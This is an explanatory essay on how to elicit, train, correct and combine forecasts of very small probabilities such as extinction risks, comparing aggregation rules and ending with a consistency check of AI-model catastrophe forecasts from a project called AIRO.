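These gains are impressive for an hour of training. The trained group was more accurate at both the beginning and the end of each nine-month tournament. Trained participants who returned the next year stayed in that group and received the new year's training, so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit of a single hour would have lasted.

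It is harder to say which part of the training worked. In the last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who compared the event with similar past events did best. None of the political advice was associated with better scores. But forecasters chose which principles to use, so good forecasters may have been more likely to choose comparisons. Training also seems to have made people work harder on each question. In the third year, trained people averaged 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained people 1.9. Chang and colleagues estimate that this extra practice accounts for part of the gain in some years.

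Few, if any, of the questions can have had a true probability below 1%, because the organisers aimed for questions between 10% and 90%. The average Brier score would also have barely changed if training had made every forecast of a rare event perfect, or ten times worse. In the first year, training improved the average score by 0.04. On the same scale, correcting a forecast of 0.1% to a true 1% improves the expected score by about 0.00016, which is 250 times less.

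The advice to start from similar past events should still help with asteroids, but less with engineered pandemics, which have no clear precedent.

### Practising on small numbers

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on extinction risks, Karger and colleagues suggested that forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before being asked about human extinction. Some worlds would be stable, like a climate model in which disturbances die out, and others would contain feedback that could make a small problem grow quickly. The organisers would know the true probabilities because they could run each simulation as often as they liked. Karger and colleagues warned, however, that a century of research had shown that training in one subject rarely improves performance in another.

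A simpler kind of practice uses real risks with known frequencies. A trainer could ask for the yearly chance that an American dies from a lightning strike, a dog attack or a fall from a ladder, and reveal the answer each time. This gives feedback much faster than ordinary forecasting, where a forecaster would need thousands of cases to learn from outcomes that a 1 in 1,000 estimate was too high. Each published frequency already summarises thousands or millions of cases. After 100 questions, people would know whether they tend to be too high or too low, and by how many factors of ten.

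Training on one kind of risk might not improve people's estimates of other kinds. A person could memorise that deaths from lightning are rarer than they thought, or learn to divide all their first guesses by 100. Either would improve their score on accidental deaths without making them better at judging the risk of nuclear war. A good trial would therefore train people on one kind of risk, such as accidents, and test them on another, such as industrial failures or natural disasters. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that training on general knowledge failed to help with some other tasks, so it would be unwise to assume that training on risks would transfer better.

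In another method, an interviewer asks whether a disaster is more or less likely than a familiar event, so people don't have to decide how many zeros to write in a probability. Seven reference events spaced a factor of ten apart, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, divide the scale into eight ranges. Three comparisons are enough to find the right range, starting with the event at 1 in 10,000 and then moving up or down.

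The reference events can act as anchors, as the rarest examples seem to have done in FRI's survey of the public. Interviewers could check for this by randomly varying which event comes first. If people who start at 1 in 100 give higher final estimates than people who start at 1 in a million, the reference events are influencing the estimates.

The imaginary wheel from calibration training also relies on comparison, but it works less well for very small probabilities. Few people can feel the difference between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $1,000. A bet on extinction also makes no sense, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

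Karger and colleagues would also ask people how large a pandemic's death toll must be before the chance of exceeding it falls to 1%, or to 0.1%, instead of asking how likely a pandemic is to kill 10 million people. This suits people who have a better sense of the size of disasters than of their probability, though they still need to understand what 0.1% means.

### Breaking a risk into steps

Splitting a small risk into conditional steps can keep each probability in a range that people have some practice estimating, and the outcome of the first step may be known within a few years.

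The choice of steps matters, so Karger and colleagues proposed a measure of how useful an early event would be. Forecasters estimate the probability of the final disaster twice, once assuming that the early event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Leaving out a small constant, the measure is

evidence ratio = |average if it happens − average if it doesn't| ÷ average spread among forecasters

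The spread is the standard deviation of the forecasts in each case. Suppose forecasters put the chance of nuclear war at 4% on average if an arms treaty collapses and 1% if it survives, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both cases. The averages differ by three percentage points, so the ratio is 3. If the forecasts depended on who won a baseball championship instead of on the treaty, the two averages would be the same and the ratio would be zero.

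A useful early event must also have a reasonable chance of happening. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but they put its probability below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would change the long-run risk very little, so the best questions are about events that fall between these two in likelihood and effect on risk.

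A high ratio shows only that forecasters agree about what an event would mean. If they all wrongly believe that the treaty prevents war, the treaty will still get a high ratio. The method is therefore better for finding out what would change people's minds than for establishing the size of the risk.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute listed "methods for improving low-probability forecasts" among its forthcoming work. It does not appear to have published the results yet, so it is still unclear whether any of these methods makes estimates below 1% more accurate.

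### Testing the experts first

An analyst can find out who is already well calibrated and give their answers more weight, instead of training everyone. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this, which engineers have used for questions about nuclear safety and volcanoes.

In Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions from their own field to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the high value. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The method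 multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can earn a large weight by giving uselessly wide ones.

The score drops steeply as errors accumulate. With 20 test questions, the results look like this:

| True answers in the four ranges | Answers outside the expert's limits | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
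| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.00014 |

The third expert would have almost no influence on the final answer, and analysts often give such experts a weight of exactly zero.

Twenty questions are enough to show that an expert's ranges are much too narrow, but not to test how well anyone judges a 0.1% chance. If an expert sets a limit that the true answer has a 0.1% chance of exceeding, an analyst would need about 1,000 such questions to expect even one answer beyond it. A short test can work when the quantities are themselves frequencies. If it asks how often various valves fail, and some fail once in 100,000 uses, the experts' ranges show directly whether they can judge small probabilities. Cooke's method therefore suits reactor parts. For extinction, the analyst has to hope that people who do well on other questions are also better at this one, but the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy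 and views on long-run risk.

### Correcting the extremes with data

When there are many past forecasts and outcomes, a statistician can measure a forecaster's error and correct for it without retraining the forecaster. If events forecast at 1% have happened 2% of the time, the statistician changes future forecasts of 1% to 2%.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) studied UK wind speed forecasts in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They checked whether winds exceeded a high threshold as often as predicted, and whether the winds that did so were as strong as predicted. All three types of statistical model they tested, from a simple formula to a flexible neural network, failed these checks.

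Wessel and colleagues then changed how the models learned. Normally a model adjusts its settings to get the best average score on past data. They added a penalty:

total loss = average score + γ × miscalibration in the tail

A larger γ penalizes errors about extreme winds more heavily. This improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened calibration overall. For example, if a model has a single setting for how much wind speeds vary, raising that setting enough to give storms the right probability also makes ordinary days look more uncertain than they are.

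Two papers from autumn 2026 reduce this conflict by correcting the model's forecasts afterwards instead of changing the model. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the possible outcomes into regions and correct the forecast within each one separately. They then rescale the regions so that each has the right total probability. They tested this on electricity prices, which occasionally fall below zero when supply exceeds demand. Forecasts of negative prices became much better calibrated, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

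*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) presents a method that corrects only the part of a predicted distribution above one threshold, such as the wind speed at which a bridge must close. If the model gives a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and the right figure is 2%, the method raises that probability to 2% and scales the probability below the threshold down from 99% to 98%, keeping the shape of that part of the distribution. Calibration at the threshold improved on average across eight datasets, but sometimes at the expense of overall calibration or other scores, so the trade-off has become smaller in some applications but has not disappeared.

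Fitting these corrections requires data on many extreme events. If an event happens k times in the data, its estimated frequency is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√k. Checking forecasts of 0.1% to within about a third therefore requires 10 events, or about 10,000 forecasts. Checking them to within a tenth requires about 100,000. Weather services can collect that many forecasts, but there has been no nuclear war since 1945, so there are no events to which a correction could be fitted.

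### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Money can't easily make up for the lack of outcomes. The Good Judgment Project paid people up to $250 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and let them see how they ranked. Paying for accuracy would have done little to improve estimates of small probabilities, because extra care with probabilities near 0 or 1 barely improves a forecaster's score under the usual scoring rules. For a question about 2100, the payment would also arrive too late to motivate anyone.

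Karger and colleagues advocate reciprocal scoring, which pays people immediately. The organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Closer predictions earn higher rewards. If each team believes that the other is carefully looking for the truth, and neither knows anything special about the other's opinions, its best prediction is its own careful estimate.

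Reciprocal scoring has a clear advantage for rare events. When a forecaster says 0.1% and the other team's median is 1%, the organisers can see the tenfold difference at once and set the reward accordingly. With ordinary scoring, they would need hundreds or thousands of resolved questions to detect it. But reciprocal scoring measures only the distance between the two teams, so it can't show which of them is closer to the truth.

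Reciprocal scoring has done well in tests on short-range questions. In an experiment published in 2021, Karger and others scored some forecasters on outcomes and others on how well they predicted a skilled group's forecasts, and found no statistically detectable difference in accuracy between the two methods. They then used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many people would die of COVID-19 under different policies, most of which no government would ever try. The estimates looked reasonable, but nobody could check them.

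However, the method rewards conformity. If both teams say 1% when the evidence supports 0.01%, both get the top score. A forecaster who discovers the mistake will lose money by reporting it, unless they expect the other team to discover it too. Famous estimates make this worse, because the payments can then reward anchoring. Someone who believes 0.1%, but knows that the other team has read Ord's 10% estimate for AI, may do best by predicting something in between.

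There is some evidence that forecasters do think this way. After the COVID-19 study, 19 participants answered a survey about whether they had reported exactly what they believed. Only 12 said they always had, and the other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The most common reason was that they expected their own team's median to be a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. This difference is very small compared with the disagreements about extinction, but the COVID-19 participants had no well-known estimate to copy.

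Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. In response, they recommend that organisers choose forecasters with proven records, keep the teams from communicating and make lazy strategies unattractive, so that the only sensible approach left is to look for the truth. Organisers should also pair questions about the distant future with questions that will soon have answers, and trust reciprocal scores only to the extent that they predict real outcomes. Karger and colleagues call these scores a "silver standard", with actual outcomes as the gold standard.

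These precautions deal with laziness and collusion better than with shared mistakes. Careful, honest teams that rely on the same sources can still make the same mistakes, and accuracy on questions about next year doesn't rule this out for questions about 2100. Karger and colleagues predict that reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, because people who will soon receive a score take more care. Testing this would require questions that take ten or twenty years to resolve, and the test would still mostly cover ordinary events, because too few of the rare ones would have happened.

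## How should very different small estimates be combined?

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of a disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 1 in a million. Four common ways of combining these estimates into a single figure give answers that differ by a factor of about two million.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected deaths a year if the disaster kills a million people |
|---|---|---|
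| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 22,000 |
| Median | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Average log-odds | 0.065% | 650 |
| Average log-odds, extremized by 2.5 | 1 in 94 million | 0.01 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five probabilities divided by five, and the median is the middle one. To average log-odds, an analyst converts the estimates to −0.95, −2.00, −3.00, −4.00 and −6.00, averages them to get −3.19, and converts that back to a probability. Statisticians also call this the geometric mean of the odds. Extremizing multiplies −3.19 by a factor, here 2.5, which moves the probability further from 50%.

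Most of these rules give similar results for ordinary events. If five people say 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the mean and the median are both 60%, and averaging log-odds gives 61%. Only extremizing gives a very different figure, 75%. Near 50%, log-odds rise almost linearly with percentages, so it makes little difference which one is averaged, but below 1% the choice matters.

The choice of method can decide whether a government acts. A $100 million-a-year measure that prevents this disaster would cost about $4,500 per death prevented if the mean is right, and about $9 billion if the extremized figure is right.

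### Sevilla and Ord on averaging log-odds

In a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended averaging log-odds by default, partly because the mean of the probabilities barely responds to very low estimates. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with much better information gives it 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider gave 0.01%. Averaging log-odds gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

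The other reason to average log-odds is that the result is the same whether the government combines the estimates before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn something that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by ten. With averaged log-odds, the combined figure rises from 0.065% to 0.64% in either order. With the mean, updating first gives 12.6%, while averaging first gives 18.5%.

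This property is attractive only if the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. If one expert predicted the evidence and another was surprised by it, the first deserves more weight, but a rule with fixed weights can't make that adjustment.

Toby Ord replied that averaging log-odds can lead to bad decisions. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500, with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if the probabilities are averaged directly and about 5 if their log-odds are averaged. If the second expert says 1 in a billion instead, averaging log-odds makes the gamble worth less than the certain 10 even when the prize is 500,000. If that expert says zero, no prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. Ord thought this was plainly wrong when the other expert still gives a 10%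 chance.

With the same arithmetic, one overconfident expert could cancel everyone else's warnings about a catastrophe. A commenter objected that two well-calibrated forecasters would almost never disagree so widely unless one of them practically knew the answer. Ord answered that scientists often report a calculated figure such as 10⁻¹² without allowing for errors in the model. Another commenter suggested interviewing the scientists, giving the transcripts to skilled forecasters, and combining the forecasters' probabilities instead.

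Ord also showed that no rule can combine estimates correctly from the numbers alone. For example, suppose a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to three players, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it. The correct combined estimate is therefore 100%, but any average of the two estimates is 50%.

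Sevilla later refined the recommendation, favoring the mean for estimates from models with mutually exclusive assumptions and averaged log-odds for estimates from people who have already weighed all the evidence and arguments they know of. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean when one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the reader does not know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, compared with 3.2% for averaged log-odds.

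Sevilla's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to catastrophes. Many experts start from a model and then adjust its result after hearing what others think, so their estimates are partly the results of rival models and partly considered opinions.

### If one of the five models is right

The argument for the mean is strongest when exactly one of the five estimates is right and all five are equally likely to be. The overall probability is then 2.2%, by the same reasoning that Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments. The 10% estimate contributes about 90% of this total. If that estimate has only a 2% chance of being right, and the other four share the rest equally, the combined probability falls to 0.47%.

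Past outcomes can help set these weights. Suppose the five figures come from models of nuclear war. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of 81 years without one would be only 0.02%. Weighting each model by the probability of those 81 years under that model lowers the mean from 2.2% to 0.16%. This almost eliminates the 10% model but hardly changes the relative weights of the 0.01% and 1-in-a-million models.

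An analyst should also average the quantity that matters for the decision. Converting the mean yearly risk of 2.2% into a risk over a century gives 89%, but converting each model's yearly risk first and then averaging the five results gives 35%. If one model is right for the whole century, 35% is the correct answer, because each year without a catastrophe makes the models with high risks less plausible. Ord made the same point about an institution that might close. If its yearly chance of closing is either 10% or 0.1%, its expected life is either about 10 years or about 1,000, which averages to 505. Averaging the two yearly chances first would suggest a life of only 20 years.

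Equal weights are especially misleading when several models share a source. For example, Denkenberger's and Sandberg's estimates of the damage from nuclear war should count as one model. All the available models may also be wrong in the same way, and then no weighted mean of their results is reliable.

### Outliers and copied answers

The median is the simplest protection against careless extreme answers. In the example, it stays at 0.1% if the highest estimate rises from 10% to 90%, or if the lowest falls from 1 in a million to zero. This helps in surveys where some people write "50%" or "0" without meaning it as an estimate.

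But the median gives no extra weight to someone who knows much more than the others. Suppose a senior official says the government has a 90% chance of adopting an unusual policy, while everyone else says 1%. The median is still 1%, even though the official may have seen the draft law.

Copied estimates are a more serious problem. Suppose two more people join the five experts, and both repeat the 1% after reading an essay by the expert who gave it. The median rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The estimate from averaging log-odds rises from 0.065% to 0.14%, and the mean falls slightly, to 1.9%. None of these changes reflects new evidence. An analyst who knows about the essay can count its 1% once, but no one can tell from the numbers alone which estimates are copies.

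### Extremizing away from what?

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. Baron and colleagues argued in 2014 that if every forecaster says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An expert who sees one flip land heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts see different flips and both see heads, their combined forecast should be 3/4, which is further from the original 1/2 than either expert's forecast. If they both saw the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out.

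The usual methods push forecasts away from 50%, but Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the starting point should be the probability everyone had before seeing their own evidence. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. The forecasters have all included the 10% in their estimates, so averaging them counts it too heavily. Extremizing corrects for this:

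combined log-odds = start + factor × (average log-odds − start)

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary average. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives the exact formula for forecasters who start from the same probability and then see entirely separate evidence. The formula amounts to a factor equal to the number of forecasters, 5 in the example. The table shows how the combined probability of the disaster depends on the starting probability and the factor. The factor of 1.55 fitted past Metaculus forecasts well.

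| Shared starting probability | Factor 1.55 | Factor 2.5 | Factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 94 million | 1 in 9 quadrillion |
| 1% | 0.014% | 0.001% | 1 in 93 million |
| 0.1% | 0.051% | 0.033% | 0.011% |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 1.0% | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 91% | Over 99.9999% |

With a factor of 2.5, the same five estimates combine to 91% if everyone started at 1 in a million, but to 1 in 94 million if everyone started at 50%. In the first case, the expert who now says 10% must have found very strong evidence of danger, while the expert who still says 1 in a million has found no evidence either way. In the second case, all five have found evidence of safety, and the expert who says 1 in a million has found a great deal of it.

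Nobody knows what starting probability the experts had in common for human extinction, or whether they had one. Ordinary extremizing starts from 50%, which is a strange choice for an event that has never happened.

The factor is just as hard to choose. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that shared information reduces the need to extremize, and that the combined forecast should sometimes be less extreme than the average. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) also warns that extremizing isn't guaranteed to help. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing because their members are knowledgeable and share what they know. The XPT's participants argued in teams for months, and many experts on extinction read the same few books,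 so the factor for their forecasts should probably be close to 1.

### What happened on questions with known answers

Averaged log-odds have done well in tests. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues combined forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging the log-odds beat taking the mean or median of the probabilities, and extremizing the result (moving it closer to 0 or 1) improved it further.

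A forum user later compared the rules on 847 Metaculus questions. In the version below, recent forecasts had more weight than old ones. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average log-odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |

Extremizing slightly improved the Brier score but worsened the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. That is a reason for caution about extremizing very small probabilities. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice of rule for combining them. Without that weighting, averaged log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130, worse than any score in the table.

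Sevilla then tested extremizing away from a starting point other than 50%. About 36% of the Metaculus questions had resolved "yes", and extremizing away from that figure improved the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106. This supports Lichtendahl and colleagues' argument about base rates, though Sevilla knew the 36% only because the questions had already resolved.

The XPT provides some evidence for the median. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. This shows that combining forecasts helps, but not that the median is better than the other rules.

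None of these tests can show which rule to use for the five estimates. The Metaculus comparison used a scale from 1% to 99%, so three of the five experts couldn't have entered their forecasts. In an older experiment by Seaver, the mean and averaged log-odds performed about equally well, but the individual probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%. The XPT's 38 resolved questions are too few to test probabilities far below 1%.

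Researchers could run a better test, at least for the larger differences, by collecting questions on which experts disagree as widely as the five do. By the rule of three, about 135 independent questions without a single event would show that 2.2% is too high on average. Engineering and medicine might supply that many. Showing that 0.065% is too high would take about 4,600 questions, and directly confirming a figure like 1 in 94 million would take hundreds of millions.

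### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of averaging rule was also central to an argument that AI is less dangerous than most people who study the risk believe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. A health economist asked 42 people from online forums to estimate the probability of each step in a similar six-step path, assuming that advanced AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%.

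The economist then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and averaging the log-odds of all 5,000 results gave 1.6%. The economist concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The method came from a 2018 paper in which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used it to "dissolve" the puzzle of why humans haven't seen any aliens.

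The low results come from multiplying uncertain numbers. If someone gives one step a probability of 10%, the product can't exceed 10%, even if they give every other step 100%. People who consider only a typical answer for each step can easily overlook this.

Critics had a strong argument against the 1.6%, which is that the overall risk should be the mean of the possible risks. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The second coin's overall chance of heads is the mean, 50%. By the same reasoning, the survey results imply a risk of about 9.7%. The economist's own figures also contradict the 1.6%. They give a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, which alone contributes at least 2.7% to the overall risk.

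Another objection was that the method mixes answers from people with different views. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a probability of 10% and another gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are 1 in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two people lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several answers of 10%. The lower mean would be right if the two people disagreed about each step for unrelated reasons. But someone who is pessimistic about controlling AI may give high answers to several steps for the same reason. The economist tested this by keeping each person's six answers together.

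| How to combine the survey answers | Mean | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mix different people's answers | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix, after removing the top and bottom 10% of answers for each step | not reported | About 7% |

Removing the most extreme answers raised the estimate obtained by averaging log-odds from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers accounted for much of the original result. Other critics noted that AI could cause a catastrophe by a route that skips some of the six steps. In a separate survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest estimate was 1.9%. The 1.6% figure is below every estimate in that survey, which makes it an odd summary of what such people believe, though it could still be right because people who choose to work on a danger may overestimate it.

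The economist accepted that there was a case for the mean, but said the spread of the results mattered more. A homeowner who hears that houses in the area have a 10% yearly risk of fire might buy insurance. If the real risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the rest, the homeowner should find out who did the wiring. In the same way, learning whether AI is very dangerous or nearly safe could be more useful than refining an average.

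This is a good argument for research, but the survey can't show how many "safe" and "dangerous" worlds there are. One person may be certain the risk is 50%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Both will answer 50%, although only the second thinks there is something important to find out.

### When nobody knows how the forecasts are related

Some researchers have recently looked for rules for combining forecasts that work reasonably well however the forecasts depend on each other. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) consider two experts who report honest probabilities to someone who must combine them without knowing what evidence the experts saw or what probabilities they started from. They measure a rule by its regret, which is how much larger its expected squared error is than that of someone who knows everything the experts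 know.

If the experts' evidence is independent once the true state of the world is fixed, a rule based on log-odds keeps the worst-case regret below 0.026, and no rule can get it below about 0.023. But if the evidence could be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25. A rule that ignores the experts and always answers 50% already guarantees a regret of at most 0.25.

These guarantees are of little use for small probabilities. A forecaster who was wrong by 16 percentage points every time would have a regret of 0.026. Calling a 2.2% risk impossible adds only 0.0005 to the squared error. A rule could therefore be nearly optimal by this measure and still be useless for distinguishing a 1% risk from a 1-in-a-million risk.

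*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) starts from the decision instead of the forecast. In its example, a health agency must decide whether to treat patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment gives a Covid patient a benefit of 30 and does a flu patient a harm of 20. Coughs are more common with Covid and fevers with flu, but nobody has studied the two symptoms together. A rule based on fever guarantees an average benefit of 6.5. Treating everyone who coughs guarantees 8.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more.

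When there are two possible states and two possible actions, the safest strategy is generally to follow the single best source and ignore the rest. A government that must either ban or permit a technology is in roughly this position. But de Oliveira and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is on its own, and with catastrophes, people usually disagree about that.

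Guo and colleagues assume only that each forecaster is calibrated. In their example, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each of the first 60 days of a 90-day season and 2/3 on each of the last 30. Another gives 2/3 on each of the first 30 days and 1/3 on each of the remaining 60. If both are perfectly calibrated, it must rain on 20 of the first 30 days, 20 of the last 30, and none of the middle 30, when both forecasters give a 1/3 chance.

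Their method chooses the action with the best guaranteed result when calibration leaves several answers possible. It can learn from a long series of forecasts without seeing any outcomes. But it needs many repeated forecasts from people already known to be calibrated, so it can't combine just five estimates of one event from forecasters whose calibration is unknown. Nobody has a suitable series of forecasts for human extinction.

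### What to publish besides one number

A report that combines very different estimates should list all of them, without names if necessary, so that readers can try other ways of combining them. For the five experts, it could give the range (1 in a million to 10%), the median (0.1%), the mean (2.2%) and the result of averaging log-odds (0.065%). Reporting only "about 0.1%" would hide that the highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest.

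Anyone combining estimates should choose a main rule before seeing the answers and explain why it suits the decision. For a spending decision based on rival models, a mean with explicit weights is usually best. The median is safer for a large survey with many careless answers, and averaged log-odds suit a small group of careful forecasters who have all considered the same evidence. Extremizing a probability below 1% is hard to justify without a defense of both the starting point and the factor.

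They should also show the result when estimates that share a source count only once.

Log-odds cannot be averaged when an answer is zero, so any zeros must be replaced first. In the AI survey, the economist changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, which made an answer of 99.9% count as more certain than one of 100%. If one of five experts says zero, replacing it with 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion cuts the combined odds to about a quarter.

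## Do AI forecasters make the same errors?

Since September 2026, FRI has published estimates of catastrophic risk made entirely by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The best of these models now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people do. But their estimates of catastrophic risk for the next few years are inconsistent with one another, and the models can read human estimates before giving their own.

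### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects weekly forecasts from AI models in a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family (FRI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). FRI publishes the median each week, with each model counting equally.

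The main questions are about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, either from any cause or with AI as the immediate cause. The table shows the models' medians on 10 September 2026, next to the answers FRI's panel of human experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Period | AI-caused, models | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, models | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
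| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the models' estimates were two to three times as high as the experts'. The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so both middle forecasts must have been at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5's estimate was at most a third of any of theirs.

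AIRO also covers smaller disasters, such as epidemics and cyberattacks. A disaster can meet a severity threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses. AIRO's forecasts for these disasters therefore aren't directly comparable with estimates of deaths alone, such as the 0.3% a year from FRI's earlier study of epidemics.

### Do the numbers fit together?

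Nobody can check these estimates against outcomes yet, but anyone can check them against each other. The models put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01% for the first 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That leaves 0.46% for the 3.3 years in between, or about 0.14% a year, which is 14 times the rate in the first year. The same calculation for the other periods gives these average yearly rates:

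| Period | AI-caused | Any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.10% |

The jump after the first year could reflect a real expectation that the risk will increase. Perhaps no AI system can cause 800 million deaths today, but one might be able to by 2029. The four models' risk estimates do rise with AI capability. Their estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 overall under the assumption that the best AI in March 2027 would score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

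A smooth rise doesn't fit the later figures well, though. If the risk starts at 0.01% a year, it has to grow about 2.7-fold every year to reach a total of 0.47% by the end of 2030. By then it would be about 0.5% a year, almost twice the average that the models' estimates imply for the next two decades. To match those estimates, the risk would have to peak around 2030 and then fall. That is possible, for instance if people learn to control advanced AI soon after building it, but it is a much more specific prediction than the headline figures imply.

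The last column, which roughly shows the risk from everything except AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, is harder to explain. It rises sixfold after the first year and then falls by almost half, and there is no obvious reason to expect the risk of nuclear war to do this. AI might make other disasters more likely without being their immediate cause, but then the rate should not fall again after 2030. A disaster that starts late in the first year may also not kill 10% of humanity until after that year ends, which would lower the first figure. But this would explain a sixfold difference only if most such disasters took many months to kill that many people.

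The remaining explanation is that the models handle small numbers coarsely. A model may give 0.01% for "almost certainly not this year", as a person might, without calculating what that implies for later years. Subtracting one median from another is only approximate, because the result needn't equal the median difference, and with four models one unusual answer can matter. Still, the human experts' estimates imply a much steadier risk from AI, at about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% from then until 2050 and 0.06% afterwards.

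FRI could distinguish the two explanations by asking fresh copies of each model about single years, such as 2028, without showing them the other questions. If a sharp rise explains a model's forecasts, its answer for 2028 should be far above 0.01%. If it gives 0.01% for every year, the total by 2030 should be about 0.04%, not 0.47%.

### Parity on ordinary questions

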